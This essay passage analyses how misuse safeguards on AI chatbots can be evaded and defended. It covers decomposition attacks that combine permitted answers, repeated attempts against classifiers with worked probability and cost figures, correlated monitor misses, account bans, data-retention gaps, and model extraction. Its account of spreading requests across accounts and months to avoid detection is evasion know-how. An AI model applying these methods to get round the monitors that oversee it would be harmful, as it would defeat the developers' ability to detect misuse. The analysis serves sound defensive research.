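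An attacker may be able to work out forbidden information from permitted answers. Suppose a company's chatbot may reveal a team's total pay but never one person's salary. An employee asks for the total in May, which is $30,000, and again in June, after Priya has left, when it is $25,200. Both answers are allowed, but the employee can subtract one from the other to learn that Priya earned $4,800 a month.

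Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user can get a forbidden result past a filter that checks each request separately if the result can be split into harmless parts and the user knows how to combine them. The filter could stop this only by refusing things that other people need for ordinary reasons. More computing power wouldn't help, because the filter would already be classifying every part correctly.

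The argument is weakest where it assumes that the user knows how to combine the parts. As Glukhov and colleagues note, a model that can output the letters of the alphabet can in principle output any forbidden text one letter at a time, but a user who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. Composition is most dangerous when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who uses a weaker model without safeguards to combine the parts, so he may not need to know how. This works only if the weaker model is capable enough to combine them.

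One defense is to limit what the answers reveal. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines such a limit and finds that stricter limits make the answers less useful. If the chatbot rounded pay totals to the nearest $10,000, both months would come to $30,000 and Priya's salary would stay secret, but the company's accountant would have to get the exact totals elsewhere.

The other reply is to judge requests together. An exchange classifier already does some of this within one conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that also reads related earlier conversations. That monitor caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 75% and 2.7% for a standard monitor. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker might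 already have got some of what they wanted. This is an improvement, but even the lowest false positive rate would mean refusing something in about 24,000 of every million harmless conversations.

A monitor can connect requests only if it has evidence that they belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares a group that pools its answers with independent users who send exactly the same requests. A monitor can't tell the two cases apart from the requests alone. It would need other evidence, such as a shared means of payment.

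### Enough attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of evading the classifier, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and about a 95% chance in 3,000. For any fixed chance above zero, an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely will almost certainly succeed eventually.

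But the developer can stop him from continuing. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting his account closed before he succeeds. The chance that he succeeds before losing the account is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.02) ≈ 4.8%

He can open more accounts, and with twenty of them his chance is back to about 62%. What the ban has changed is the price. If an attempt costs $0.10 and a replacement account costs $50, the average cost of a success is

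(0.10 + 0.02 × 50) ÷ 0.001 = $1,100

Without bans, the attack would cost $100. These invented figures illustrate how the developer can raise the attacker's costs by catching more attempts, closing accounts sooner or making new accounts harder to get.

Attempts usually aren't independent, which changes the calculation again. Suppose one attacker in a hundred has a technique that works a tenth of the time, and the others have nothing that works. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 1,000 attempts each, only about 1% of the attackers will have succeeded, compared with 63% if attempts were independent. This is much better for the developer, but the successful attackers can succeed again in about ten tries until the developer discovers their technique.

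Classifiers' mistakes can be correlated too. If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when the misses are independent, but 5% do when both miss the same attacks. Multiplying the miss rates of several layers can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. Combining monitors barely helped in Karne's tests, where only one of 21 pairs missed fewer requests than the best single monitor (133 compared with 153).

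### Slow and costly enough to detect

Anthropic doesn't claim that it can rule out evasion. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

This is a good reply to the argument from repetition, because every failed attempt uses up some of the attacker's resources and gives the developer another chance to notice him. It works less well if one success is enough to do the damage. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies needs a jailbreak that lasts, but someone who needs one crucial answer about a weapon only needs it to work once, and closing his account afterward won't take the answer back.

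It only partly addresses composition. An attacker who asks only for permitted things has no failed attempts, so he doesn't risk a ban in the usual way, but he does have to divide up the task and combine the results. To catch him, the developer has to connect his requests later, and Anthropic deletes most of the traffic it stores for Fable 5 after 30 days. If he spreads his requests over several months, Anthropic might never have all of them on record at the same time.

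The computing-power theorem is harder to answer if we accept its assumptions, because the attacker in the proof can write each prompt quickly and the prompt almost always works. Anthropic's aim is reasonable only because deployed models are probably not like the one in the proof. Whether they are depends on how companies train them, which mathematics can't establish.

The aim also depends on the developer's control over access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that once a developer has published an open-weight model, it may be impossible to fix the safeguards on a large scale.

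### When volume is what counts

Unlike someone who wants one dangerous answer, someone who wants to copy a model gains very little from a single reasoning trace. If a classifier blocks a share c of his requests, n requests give him n × (1 − c) answers. If it blocks 95%, he has to send 20 million requests to collect a million answers, which gives the developer many more chances to detect him.

Closing accounts sooner also hurts someone attempting extraction more than someone seeking one piece of weapons information. If Anthropic had closed each account in the February campaigns after 67 exchanges, a tenth of the average, the laboratories would have needed about 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Making extraction slow and expensive is therefore a more realistic aim than doing the same for a single piece of weapons information.

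However, extraction is also an almost perfect example of composition, because each answer is harmless and helps a rival only when combined with the others. More computing power therefore wouldn't help a classifier that judges one exchange at a time.

This weakens the case for refusing a single self-analysis request. If the expense-claims developer asks once for the full reasoning behind a verdict, giving it to her would add almost nothing to what a rival could collect. A company such as Anthropic could allow each account a few such requests and become stricter as the number grew. But an allowance of ten a day would give someone with 24,000 accounts 240,000 traces a day, so the allowance would have to be very small unless the company could tell which accounts belonged together.
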